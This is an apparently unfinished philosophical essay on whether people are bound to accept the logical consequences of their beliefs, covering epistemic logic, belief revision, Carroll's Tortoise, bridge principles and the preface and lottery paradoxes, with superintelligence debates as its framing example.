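# Do people accept what follows from their beliefs? Logical consistency, human reasoning and arguments about superintelligence

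## What it means to be bound by the consequences of one's beliefs

The logical consequences of a person's beliefs are the claims that must be true if those beliefs are true. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far these consequences bind the person who holds the beliefs. Whether people actually reason as if they were bound is a separate question. The disagreement matters in practice in the debate over superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly every field, because people on both sides commonly set out premises and treat anyone who grants them as obliged to grant the conclusion.

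In the simplest case, a person believes A, believes that if A then B, and finds B unacceptable. Take a shopper who thinks it wrong to cause an animal serious pain for the sake of a pleasant meal. She also thinks that if this is wrong, so is buying most supermarket meat, but she is not prepared to believe that her own weekly shopping is wrong. She can make her beliefs consistent in three ways. She can accept B and conclude that her shopping is wrong. She can give up A, perhaps by deciding that animal pain matters less than she had supposed. Or she can give up the conditional, perhaps by deciding that one customer makes no difference to how farmers treat animals. People in her position often keep all three opinions and stop thinking about the conflict.

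### Entailment, belief and commitment

Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. *Modus ponens* goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"; *modus tollens* goes from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Beliefs are *consistent* when they can all be true together. The shopper's three beliefs (A, the conditional, and not-B) are inconsistent. Any two of them are consistent with each other but entail that the third is false. An opponent might use modus ponens to push her towards B, while a friend might use modus tollens to conclude that A is false. Both rely on the same conditional, and neither makes a logical mistake.

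A set of beliefs is *deductively closed* when it contains everything that follows from it. Lacking closure is a much less serious failing than inconsistency. Someone who believes A and the conditional but has never considered B may still have only true beliefs. The shopper has considered B and rejected it, so at least one of her beliefs is false.

Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and a person with a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises need not be as confident of what they jointly entail. (Over many premises the doubt adds up, which is how the author in the preface paradox can believe each statement in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake.)

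Logicians separate *explicit* beliefs, which a person actively holds to be true, from *implicit* beliefs, which follow from what she believes whether or not she has noticed. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, builds a logic on this distinction. An agent's explicit beliefs form a list, which need not include everything that follows from them. Her implicit beliefs are whatever follows from the list together with the common ground, the information that all the agents take for granted. In his example, two agents each believe p, the first also believes that the second believes p, and it is common ground that p implies q. Neither has q on the list, but both implicitly believe it, and the first implicitly believes that the second does. People often make that last attribution when they argue ("so you must think q"), but it depends on the common ground. If the second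 agent does not share the assumption that p implies q, nothing on his list yields q and the attribution is wrong.

A person's *commitments* are what others can hold her to in an argument because of what she has said or granted, whether or not she believes it. A debater who grants a premise she thinks false still has to answer when her opponent draws a conclusion from it. The philosopher Isaac Levi extended the notion to belief itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), he held that we are committed to believing all the logical consequences of our beliefs, and that we typically fall short of this commitment. By Levi's standard, the shopper is committed to B. She is also committed to not-B, since she believes it, so she can learn from the standard only that she must revise at least one of her beliefs.

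### Logical omniscience

Many formal models contain no gap between belief and commitment. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of modern epistemic logic, represents what a person knows by the set of situations, or "possible worlds", that her information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the method with Zoe, who cannot see her yard. She can hear whether there is a hen in it, because the hen always clucks, but not whether there is a dog, because the dog never barks. There are four possibilities: hen and dog, hen alone, dog alone, and neither. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two without a hen. She knows whatever is true in all the remaining worlds, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

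Suppose p entails q, so that q is true in every world where p is true. If p is true in all the worlds that Zoe considers possible, then q is too, and by the definition she knows q, however long or difficult it is to derive q from p. She also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every world. The assumption that an agent believes or knows every consequence of what she believes or knows is called *logical omniscience*.

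Hintikka himself warned early in the book against inferring that someone knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from it, since he may not see the connection. He proposed saying instead that, given what the person knows, q is "defensible" and its denial "indefensible". Roderick Chisholm and others objected that "indefensible" is a term of reproach, when the person's only fault is limited cognitive capacity.

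No one can work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but would find it harder to give the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes this example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and connects it with computer science, where factoring enormous numbers is, as far as anyone knows, hard for both people and conventional computers. A deductively closed set of arithmetical beliefs would contain the factors of every such number. Any deductively closed set would also be infinite. "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" entails "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and any other clause can be added with "or" in the same way, so no finite reasoner could work through them all, even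 if each step were easy.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic. If people already knew everything that follows from what they know, nobody could learn anything just by thinking, and Stalnaker pointed out that this would make most of philosophy inexplicable. There is also no clear line between what a person knows and what she could work out. In Aaronson's example, a reader has probably seen before that 91 is not prime, but may need a while to recall it. The same reader has probably never seen that 83190 is not prime, but will agree at once.

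All of this excuses people who miss remote consequences of their beliefs, but it hardly excuses the shopper, because her unwelcome conclusion follows in one step from beliefs she already has in mind.

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to model a reasoner who misses some consequences of their beliefs. The last column of the table below applies each one to someone who has not found the factors of 1591.

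| Repair | The agent knows a sentence when … | The person who has not factored 1591 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | it is on a list of the sentences she knows | has no sentence about the factors on her list |
| Awareness | it is true in all the worlds she considers possible, and she is aware of it | is not aware of the sentence that gives the factors |
| Algorithmic knowledge | her procedure for answering questions returns "Yes" | has a procedure that returns "?" |
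| Impossible worlds | it is true in all the worlds she considers possible, some of which may break the laws of logic | considers a world possible in which 1591 is prime |

In their most permissive versions, the four methods are equivalent. For any finite list of sentences, even an incomplete or contradictory one, each method yields a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. As a result, no principle of reasoning about knowledge holds in general, since an agent may know A and "if A then B" without knowing B. The methods stop being equivalent once the modeller requires the agent to consider at least one logically ordinary world possible. Everything she accepts must then be true in that world. An awareness model that meets this requirement can describe somebody who has overlooked B, but not the shopper, who accepts A, "if A then B" and not-B. An impossible-worlds model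 can describe the shopper only if every world she considers possible is an impossible one.

Aaronson also complains that a bare list of what a person knows doesn't help explain how or why the person knows it. He prefers to think of much knowledge as an ability to answer questions of some kind in a reasonable amount of time, and such abilities can be closed under rules without becoming unlimited. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a short list of basic functions and ways of combining them. One of the rules is that if f and g are efficiently computable, so is f applied to the result of g. The functions one can build from the list are exactly those a computer can work out in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Whether closure produces omniscience therefore depends on what one closes and under which rules.

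Some recent work on the problem concerns people who lack a concept, however well they reason. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt another of Stalnaker's examples. William III of England knew that England could avoid war with France. This is logically equivalent to the proposition that England can avoid war with France and either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France. William had no notion of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say he knew the longer proposition. In their model, an agent is therefore ignorant of whether something is so if her information leaves it open or if she does not grasp what the proposition is about.

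### Revising a set of beliefs

Closure returns in the best-known theory of how a rational agent changes her mind. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and the literature calls it AGM after their initials. They represented a person's beliefs by a deductively closed set of sentences, K, and defined three operations on it. *Expansion* adds a sentence p, with everything that then follows, and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes p, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer entails it. *Revision* adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Revision needs no separate machinery, because one can first contract by the negation of p and then expand by p:

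K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Contraction, or giving up beliefs, is the hard part. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, explains why with a database of four sentences: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. Together they entail that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four sentences has to go, and logic alone does not determine which. Even someone who drops the generalisation about swans has to decide how much of it to keep. She could believe that all European swans except this one are white, or that all are white except some of the Swedish ones.

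AGM contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that do not entail the unwanted sentence, selects the best of these, and keeps what the selected subsets have in common. The best subsets are those that keep the more *entrenched* beliefs, the ones the agent is less willing to give up. Gärdenfors tied entrenchment to usefulness in inquiry, so a law of nature should in general outlast a report of a single fact. A generalisation that explains very little can be less entrenched than a single fact, and few people would deny that Sweden is in Europe to keep believing that European swans are white. Entrenchment also has to respect some logical relations. If p entails q, then q is at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and keep p while their beliefs remain closed under entailment. A conjunction is as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts.

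Suppose the shopper's closed set contains A and the conditional, and therefore B, and she now revises by not-B. If A is more entrenched than the conditional, she gives up the conditional and keeps A. If the conditional is more entrenched than B, she keeps the conditional and gives up A. Two people who start from the same beliefs and meet the same objection can therefore both follow the theory exactly and still end up disagreeing, because different beliefs are more entrenched for each of them.

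The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision gives an example of two people whose beliefs have the same logical consequences but who respond differently to the same news. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she will not. To predict this difference, we need to know which beliefs each man holds in their own right and which he merely derives from them. Logicians record the beliefs held in their own right in a *belief base*, a set of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them.

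Belief bases can also represent the shopper while her beliefs conflict. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so the only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence. If she left her conflict unresolved, an AGM model would represent her as believing that the moon is made of cheese. But there are many inconsistent belief bases, and one of them can contain her three conflicting opinions about meat along with sensible ones about the moon.

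AGM revision also assumes that the agent always accepts the new sentence, whatever beliefs she must give up for it, and this assumption has drawn more criticism. Real people find some claims so implausible that nothing would make them believe them. Makinson responded in 1997 with "screened revision", in which the agent has a core of beliefs that she never gives up. She accepts new information if it is consistent with the core and otherwise ignores it. If not-B belongs to a person's core, no argument for B will persuade her, however strong its premises seemed to her beforehand. The model is consistent and fairly lifelike, but it doesn't establish whether she is right to have such a core.

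### Three questions

Experiments on reasoning and studies of religious and political belief provide evidence of what people do when their beliefs have an unwelcome consequence. What they ought to do is a normative question. Gilbert Harman denied that facts about what implies what are rules for what to infer, and he proposed principles for agents with limited resources. A third question is what a model of a reasoner may assume, and the answer depends on the model's purpose. Assuming logical omniscience is harmless in the example of Zoe's yard, but Halpern and Pucella point out that it ruins an analysis of computer security, where one may want to represent an adversary's inability to factor a large number.

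An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. If most people leave conflicts between their beliefs unresolved, that does not show that they are permitted to, and AGM does not describe how they reason. Closed belief sets make the mathematics simpler, but that gives nobody a duty to believe infinitely many things. When someone in the debate over superintelligence says "you accept the premises, so you must accept the conclusion", they may be predicting what the listener will believe, demanding that she accept the conclusion, or describing an idealised reasoner who shares her premises. The claim about the idealised reasoner needs only a valid argument. The prediction needs evidence about people, and the demand needs a reason why she should give up her doubts about the conclusion rather than one of the premises.

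## Carroll's Tortoise: accepting the premises and refusing the conclusion

The shopper refuses her conclusion because she finds it unacceptable. The Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* has no objection to the conclusion but still will not draw it. The philosophy journal *Mind* published the three-page dialogue in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical paradox he had published the year before drew answers at once. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

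Achilles is sitting on the Tortoise's back with a notebook. The Tortoise asks him to write down two steps from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry, and the conclusion that follows from them. (The letters have nothing to do with the A and B of the shopper's beliefs.)

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
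- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles says that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not yet accept Z. One accepts that Z follows from A and B but doubts A and B. The other accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows from them. Achilles agrees that logic does not yet require either reader to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

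Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z. He points out that he might accept A, B and C and fail to see that Z follows, so Achilles asks him to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and asks what would happen if he still refused to accept Z. "Then Logic would take you by the throat ..." says Achilles. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, and has Achilles enter it as E. Some months later they are still adding steps. The notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one.

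Adding premises cannot help Achilles, because A and B already entail Z, and the argument is no more valid with C or D than without them. Achilles wants the Tortoise to draw the conclusion, but each time the Tortoise only accepts another premise. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, there is always a further one not yet on the list, "if all of these are true, Z must be true".

Achilles also concedes too much at the start by asking the Tortoise to accept C. A and B entail Z whether or not anybody accepts C, so a reader who accepts A and B but doubts C is already overlooking a consequence of what he believes. Achilles could have told the Tortoise this instead, though the Tortoise would no doubt have asked him to add it as another premise.

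### Rules and premises

On the usual reading, Achilles confuses a rule of inference with a premise. Modus ponens is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, and someone who writes it into the notebook has only added another premise. An editor of Carroll's text reads the Tortoise's problem more sceptically, as meant to show that nobody can justify any logical inference. The dialogue shows only that a justification made of further premises still leaves the inference to be drawn, and there may be other kinds of justification.

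Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, doubts that even the usual reading reveals anything about logic. Suppose the Tortoise agrees to accept the rule "From A and B infer Z". He would probably accept A, B and the rule, and still refuse Z. Harman agrees that the Tortoise would then not really have accepted the rule, since accepting a rule of inference means being disposed to draw the conclusion. A reasoner therefore needs such a disposition as well as premises, but Harman thinks this is true of every inference. Someone who sees smoke and concludes that there is a fire also needs a disposition to make that inference, even though it follows no rule of logic.

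He therefore took seriously the view that logic is a body of truths, like physics or chemistry but more abstract, with no special authority over reasoning. He found no philosopher who held this view without qualification, and no serious objection to it. But he did not adopt it, because he felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning.

An older tradition gives logic a much larger role. On a view that philosophers have attributed to Kant and Frege, the laws of logic are to thinking what the rules of chess are to chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* explains that a player who makes an illegal move by mistake is still playing chess if he would take the move back when someone points it out. If he keeps breaking the rules after repeated criticism, he is no longer playing. Likewise, a thinker may make logical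 mistakes, even often, but she must be able to recognise them as mistakes, perhaps with some prompting. By this standard the Tortoise is not reasoning about triangles at all, since he still refuses the conclusion after Achilles has prompted him a thousand and one times. The shopper easily meets the standard, because the conflict among her beliefs bothers her.

### Harman's challenge

Two simple principles express the ordinary idea that logic binds belief.

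- *Implication*: if a person's beliefs logically imply a claim, she ought to believe that claim.
- *Consistency*: a person ought to avoid having logically inconsistent beliefs.

The implication principle rules out inconsistent beliefs if we assume that nobody can, or ought to, believe both a claim and its negation. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, all but one of them together imply that the remaining one is false. Anyone who believed everything her beliefs implied would then hold both that remaining belief and its negation.

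Harman attacks both principles. He first distinguishes reasoning from proof. A proof is a series of sentences in which each follows from earlier ones. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it removes beliefs as well as adding them. According to modus ponens, two sentences imply a third, without exception, but this is not about what anyone believes or should come to believe. A corresponding rule for changing beliefs ("if you believe the premises, believe the conclusion") has exceptions. When the conclusion is absurd, or conflicts with other things a person has good reason to believe, she may do better to give up a premise.

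John Broome found a related fault in the implication principle. Every claim implies itself, so if people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply, they ought to believe everything they already believe, including beliefs they picked up carelessly or from a bad source.

Another difficulty is that the mind is finite, and Harman thinks it would be irrational to fill it with trivial consequences. This worry applies only to explicit beliefs. Most people implicitly believe that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and many similar sums, without storing each one. But nobody has any reason to go through these sums, or most other consequences of their beliefs, one by one. Some consequences are also impossible to work out in practice. A person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be interested in a theorem that follows from them but whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible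 universe. It makes little sense to tell her that she ought to believe the theorem.

The consistency principle has exceptions too. A person who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent may see no easy way to repair them, and she may lack the time or ability to find the best one. Harman advises her to put up with the contradiction and try to keep it isolated from her other beliefs. He thinks most people should treat many paradoxes this way. He adds that anyone who knows she is fallible should believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which already makes them inconsistent. He explains this tolerance by saying that good reasoners want their beliefs to explain as much as possible and to fit together, but also want to change no more of them than they have to, and removing every inconsistency would sometimes mean giving up too much.

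Under this advice, the shopper has an excuse for a while, because she may have children to feed and no settled view about how one customer affects a farm. It is less clear that she has one permanently, since the conflict concerns something she does every week.

Logicians who study belief revision can reply to Harman that their theories do cover giving up beliefs, so his conception of logic may be too narrow. But the AGM theory of belief revision works with deductively closed sets of beliefs, so it assumes the implication principle and cannot be used to defend it. In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) later identified the principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions. He kept a modest role for implication, writing that if a claim follows immediately from what a person believes, that "can be a reason" for her to believe it.

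### Bridge principles

John MacFarlane asked in 2004 whether some better principle could replace the two simple ones. He used the name *bridge principle* for any rule that connects a fact about entailment with what a person ought, may or has reason to believe. All the candidates begin "If these premises entail this conclusion, then …", and MacFarlane varied three things in the part that follows.

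One is the strength of the requirement. A principle may concern what a person *ought* to believe, what she *may* believe, or what she *has reason* to believe. An ought is strict, whereas a reason can be outweighed by other reasons.

The principles also differ in the attitude they require towards the conclusion. A demanding principle requires a person to believe it, while a lenient one requires only that she not disbelieve it, so she may also suspend judgement or never consider the question.

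The last is the scope of the "ought", that is, how much of the rest of the sentence it governs. Write P for "she believes the premises", Q for "she believes the conclusion" and O for "it ought to be that". The possibilities are:

- narrow scope, P → O(Q): if she believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion;
- wide scope, O(P → Q): she ought to be such that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion;
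- scope over both parts, O(P) → O(Q): if she ought to believe the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion.

Three strengths, two attitudes and three scopes combine to give eighteen principles. The simple implication principle is the narrow-scope one that uses "ought" and requires belief.

The narrow-scope version gives strange results for the shopper. She believes both premises, so she ought to believe that her shopping is wrong. But any two of her three beliefs entail that the third is false, so she also ought to reject her view of animal pain and the conditional. And since each belief entails itself, she ought to keep all three. The principle therefore requires her to believe three claims and the negation of each.

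A defender of narrow scope can correctly answer that each obligation lapses as soon as a person gives up one of the beliefs that produced it. But this doesn't answer Harman's complaint, because until she gives one up she is supposed to accept the conclusion, when she might do better to reconsider a premise.

The wide-scope version forbids only the combination of believing both premises and failing to believe the conclusion, that the shopper's shopping is wrong. She can comply by accepting the conclusion or by giving up either premise. If the principle merely forbids disbelieving the conclusion, she can also keep both premises and suspend judgement about her shopping. The principle does not determine which of these she should choose.

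Broome's objection is met if "ought" applies to both parts, so that someone who ought to believe the premises ought to believe the conclusion. If the shopper got her view of animal pain from a film she has no reason to trust, perhaps she ought not to hold it, and then this version does not oblige her to accept the conclusion. A speaker who says "you accept the premises, so you must accept the conclusion" cannot appeal to this version unless he has also shown that she ought to accept the premises.

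The table shows how five of the candidates fare against the main objections. All but the first have wide scope.

| Principle | Lets her drop a premise instead | Lets her ignore trivial consequences | Stays within her abilities | Allows for known fallibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion | no | no | no | no |
| She ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion | yes | no | no | no |
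| She ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same, but only for entailments she recognises | yes | yes | yes | no |
| She has reason not to believe the premises and disbelieve an entailed conclusion that she recognises as such | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row avoids all four objections, but it makes the requirement weaker than MacFarlane thinks it is in simple cases. He thinks a person who firmly believes the premises of an obvious argument and disbelieves the conclusion has made a mistake, even if she has other reasons for disbelieving it. If logic gives her only a reason, those other reasons might outweigh it, and then she has made no mistake.

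MacFarlane also objects to principles that cover only the entailments a person recognises. Under such principles, the less logic people know, the fewer obligations they have. But people study logic partly to find out how they ought to revise their beliefs, and he holds that these obligations apply even before people learn about them.

The Tortoise never says that Z is false; he just declines to believe it. He therefore doesn't violate a principle that forbids only disbelief, however clearly he sees that the premises entail Z. MacFarlane's test of "logical obtuseness" counts against such lenient principles, and Achilles remarks that a reader like the Tortoise would show phenomenal obtuseness. To rule out the Tortoise's refusal, a principle has to require belief. That brings back the trouble with trivial consequences, unless the requirement is limited to questions the person has some reason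 to consider.

### Advice, standards and blame

Florian Steinberger thinks that no principle could pass all these tests, because the tests apply to different questions. *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger, 2019) begins with an example from ethics. Some utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics complain that this is unhelpful, since we rarely know which action that is, and unfair, since people who try their best can still get it wrong. Steinberger replies that the principle may simply specify which actions are right, without offering advice or determining who deserves blame. If I lend a friend my bicycle and she dies in an accident while riding it to work, a utilitarian of this kind will say that lending it was wrong but that nobody should blame me.

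Principles about logic can likewise serve as *directives*, which guide a person in forming beliefs, as *evaluations*, which measure her beliefs against an ideal, or as *appraisals*, which give grounds for praising or blaming her. She has to be able to follow a directive, so Steinberger would have it start from her best estimate of what follows from what. An evaluation need not take her limits into account. If her beliefs entail a theorem she disbelieves, they fall short of the ideal, even if no human could find the proof. Appraisals lie in between, because they depend on what we can reasonably expect people to notice, which varies. A logic teacher may criticise a student for missing a step the class has covered, but not for missing one that depends on next month's material.

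The objections about trivial consequences and enormous proofs count against directives and most appraisals, but not against an ideal standard. MacFarlane's objection to principles that cover only recognised entailments counts against an ideal standard, but not against directives, which can only start from what the person knows. The freedom to drop a premise matters for all three, and Steinberger thinks wide scope is the most promising way to provide it. To allow for fallibility, he lets the weight of logical reasons depend on the situation. They are almost a strict requirement when only a few beliefs are involved, and they give way only when a great many are. The shopper has just three beliefs in conflict, so she cannot excuse herself by saying that everyone is wrong about something.

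If this is right, the two sides have partly been addressing different questions. Harman looked for directives and found none, while Hartry Field, one of his main opponents, defended an ideal standard in his later work. Both could be right. The shopper's inconsistent beliefs fall short of the ideal, and because she can see this, a friend may fairly criticise her for leaving them unchanged. But neither judgement settles which belief she should give up.

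Niko Kolodny questions whether consistency matters in its own right. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation, when the evidence supports the claim, could become consistent by keeping only the negation, but she would then be left with the belief that the evidence goes against. Kolodny concludes that her real fault was holding that belief, and that a demand for consistency apart from the evidence is a fetish for "psychic tidiness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that the argument assumes that evidence never leaves a person free to believe either of two incompatible claims, which not everyone accepts. The second is that logic would still matter indirectly, because when one claim entails another, evidence for the first should also count in favour of the second. *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* looks for common ground by working out which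 bridge principles follow from norms for belief that we have independent reasons to accept.

Kolodny's view has a practical advantage for the shopper. It directs her attention to the grounds for each of her three beliefs, and she needs to examine those grounds to choose.

### What people can be held to in debate

Other philosophers think the discussion should start with what people say to one another rather than with their private beliefs. Peter Milne argues that when a person asserts something, she offers it to others as evidence for their own inquiries. Since truths entail further truths, she has to defend the consequences of her assertion or withdraw it. Milne concludes that logic constrains at least the beliefs that make up a person's evidence. Jim MacKenzie and Catarina Dutilh Novaes go further and argue that logic primarily governs dialogue. People learn in discussion what they must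 grant and what they may refuse, and later apply the same rules to their private thoughts. Sinan Dogramaci holds a related view, that we call certain deductive rules "rational" in order to coordinate how a community reasons, so that its members can pursue knowledge together efficiently.

Several of Harman's objections are weaker when applied to debate. Debaters don't have to state the trivial consequences of what they have said. They also don't have to discover remote consequences in advance, because they need to answer a consequence only when somebody derives it. And a debater who would rather give up a premise than accept what follows from it can retract the premise, as debates ordinarily allow.

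This also makes it easier to say what the Tortoise does wrong, whatever he believes about triangles. He has told Achilles that A and B are true and that Z must be true if they are, yet he neither accepts Z nor withdraws anything he has said. He gets away with it because Achilles keeps asking him to accept more premises instead of insisting on an answer.

Someone arguing about superintelligence can use the same rule against an opponent who has granted his premises. He can fairly ask her to accept the conclusion or say which premise she takes back. If he insists that she accept the conclusion and doesn't offer the other option, he is asking for more than the rules of debate allow. Even if she can't find a premise to take back, she may still believe what she believed before.

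### One person's modus ponens

Philosophers sum up the right to take back a premise by saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay that collects examples, includes one close to the shopper's. If it is wrong to kill and eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer, it seems equally wrong to kill and eat pigs. A vegetarian may conclude that we should stop eating pigs, while somebody who is quite sure that eating pigs is acceptable may conclude that eating dogs is too.

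The best-known reversal is G. E. Moore's answer to scepticism about the external world. A sceptic might argue that people can't rule out that their senses deceive them about everything, and that unless they can, they don't know that they have hands. It follows that nobody knows that they have hands. Moore replied that he did know that he had a hand, so at least one of the sceptic's premises had to be false. He argued that his reasons for thinking he had a hand were at least as plausible to him as any the sceptic could give for those premises. Moore found the sceptic's argument unconvincing, so he differs from people who refuse on principle to act on arguments that do convince them.

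A valid argument cannot give its conclusion more support than its premises have, but it does limit the credences a person can coherently hold. Someone who thinks the conclusion is only 5 per cent likely can coherently think it at most 5 per cent likely that all the premises are true. If she started out much more confident that they were all true, then to be coherent she has to raise her credence in the conclusion or lower her credence in the premises. The argument's validity does not determine which she should do.

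When a supposition leads to a strange result, mathematicians sometimes reject the supposition and sometimes accept the result. Timothy Gowers illustrates this with two arguments that the essay quotes. Suppose first that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution that is a fraction. Then x² = 2 has such a solution, p/q, and so p² = 2q². The number of times 2 divides p² is even, and the number of times it divides 2q² is odd, so some whole number must be both even and odd. Now suppose instead that every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Then x² = −1 has one, and it cannot be positive, negative or zero, because no such number has a negative square. Mathematicians reject the first supposition because its result is absurd, but they keep the second and accept a new kind of number. They could limit the belief that every number is positive, negative or zero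 to the numbers they already had, whereas no similar restriction would make sense of a whole number that is both even and odd.

Sometimes the weakest premise is one that nobody was discussing. Derek Parfit considered the claim that fewer than one in a billion billion of the universe's possible initial conditions would have allowed life. He argued that even atheists should think it more likely that God chose conditions that allow life than that they arose by coincidence, since the probability that God exists cannot be as low as one in a billion billion. Parfit said he was assuming the cosmology to be true, but William Flesch applied the same reasoning to that assumption. He replied that the probability of an error in current cosmology cannot be that low either, and that an error is far more likely than the coincidence.

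The main danger of Moore's method is that anyone can use it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares religious believers with a person who faces strong public evidence that he committed a crime but remembers that he did not. His memory may justify him in rejecting the evidence, although nobody else can check it. Plantinga holds that Christians may likewise keep their faith in the gospels despite general biological evidence. Thomas Nagel objects that the same reasoning would let people who accept a literal biblical chronology on faith dismiss all the evidence against it as misleading. Moore's argument has the same form, so its advantage must come from the quality of his grounds for believing that he has a hand, which other people can see.

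A reversal also does not show where the original argument goes wrong. Gary Drescher, whom the essay quotes, distinguishes *countering* an argument, by giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from *invalidating* it, by finding the false premise or the step that does not follow. People who only counter each other's arguments can repeat their own indefinitely. Moore countered the sceptic by showing that some premise must be false, but we need a theory of knowledge to say which one and why.

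## The author's preface: how doubt adds up across many premises

Moore was sure that one of the sceptic's premises was false before he could say which. Many authors similarly believe that their own books contain errors they can't identify. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) starts from the custom of thanking colleagues and taking the blame for any errors that remain. This is often only politeness, but some authors mean it. R. L. Wilder wrote in a 1952 book on the foundations of mathematics that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not his colleagues' fault.

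Suppose an author believes each of the many statements in her book, s₁ to sₙ. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one statement in this book is false. That belief is the negation of "s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ", so her beliefs cannot all be true together, and she knows it. But she has only learned from experience, and Makinson calls such an author "rational though inconsistent". He thinks the same of a philosopher who expects some of his present views to turn out wrong.

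The shopper could hope to resolve her conflict by re-examining three beliefs, but the author has already checked every statement in her book. If she removes one statement at random, the rest of the book is still very likely to contain a mistake, and if she removes the admission in the preface, she is claiming that the book has no mistakes.

Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted the "perhaps unwelcome implication" that she must change some of her beliefs to have a rational set. His suggestion doesn't help her choose which ones to change.

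Thinking in terms of credences makes the author's position less puzzling. Suppose her book contains 100 claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that learning some were false would not change her confidence in the others. Her credence that all 100 are true should be 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so she should think it more likely than not that the book contains an error. With 300 such claims, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.05. These credences are coherent, and the inconsistency appears only when she turns each high credence into a plain belief.

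### Kyburg's lottery

The philosopher Henry Kyburg produced a similar result with a lottery. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough for belief, a person may believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which she knows is false.

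Philosophers call the view that belief is credence above some threshold the *Lockean thesis*, after John Locke. Raising the threshold does not solve the lottery problem, because a lottery with more tickets recreates it. A threshold of 1 would solve it, but then people could believe only what they were certain of, which is very little.

The lottery paradox is tidier than the preface paradox but less persuasive, because many philosophers deny that anyone knows before the draw that a particular ticket will lose, and some doubt that one should even believe it. By contrast, hardly anyone thinks a careful historian should stop believing what she has written.

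In both cases, the step that fails is *conjunction*, which goes from believing several claims separately to believing that they are all true. Doubt doesn't accumulate in reasoning from a single premise. If p entails q, then q is at least as probable as p, so if the credence in p is above the threshold, the credence in q is too. Doubt accumulates only when a person combines premises. A deductively closed set of beliefs contains the conjunction of everything in it, and that conjunction can fall below the threshold, so on the Lockean thesis someone who reasons well need not have closed beliefs.

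This is awkward for AGM, the theory of belief revision that Makinson helped to create, because its belief sets are closed under logical consequence. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concluded that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain reasoning, but he partly restored it as a "lossy" rule that reasoners may use if they allow for some loss.

### Adams's bound

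How much can be lost? Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone should think of a conclusion when she sees that the argument is valid but is not sure of its premises. The logician Ernest Adams had found an exact answer. Define the *uncertainty* of a claim as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

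u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

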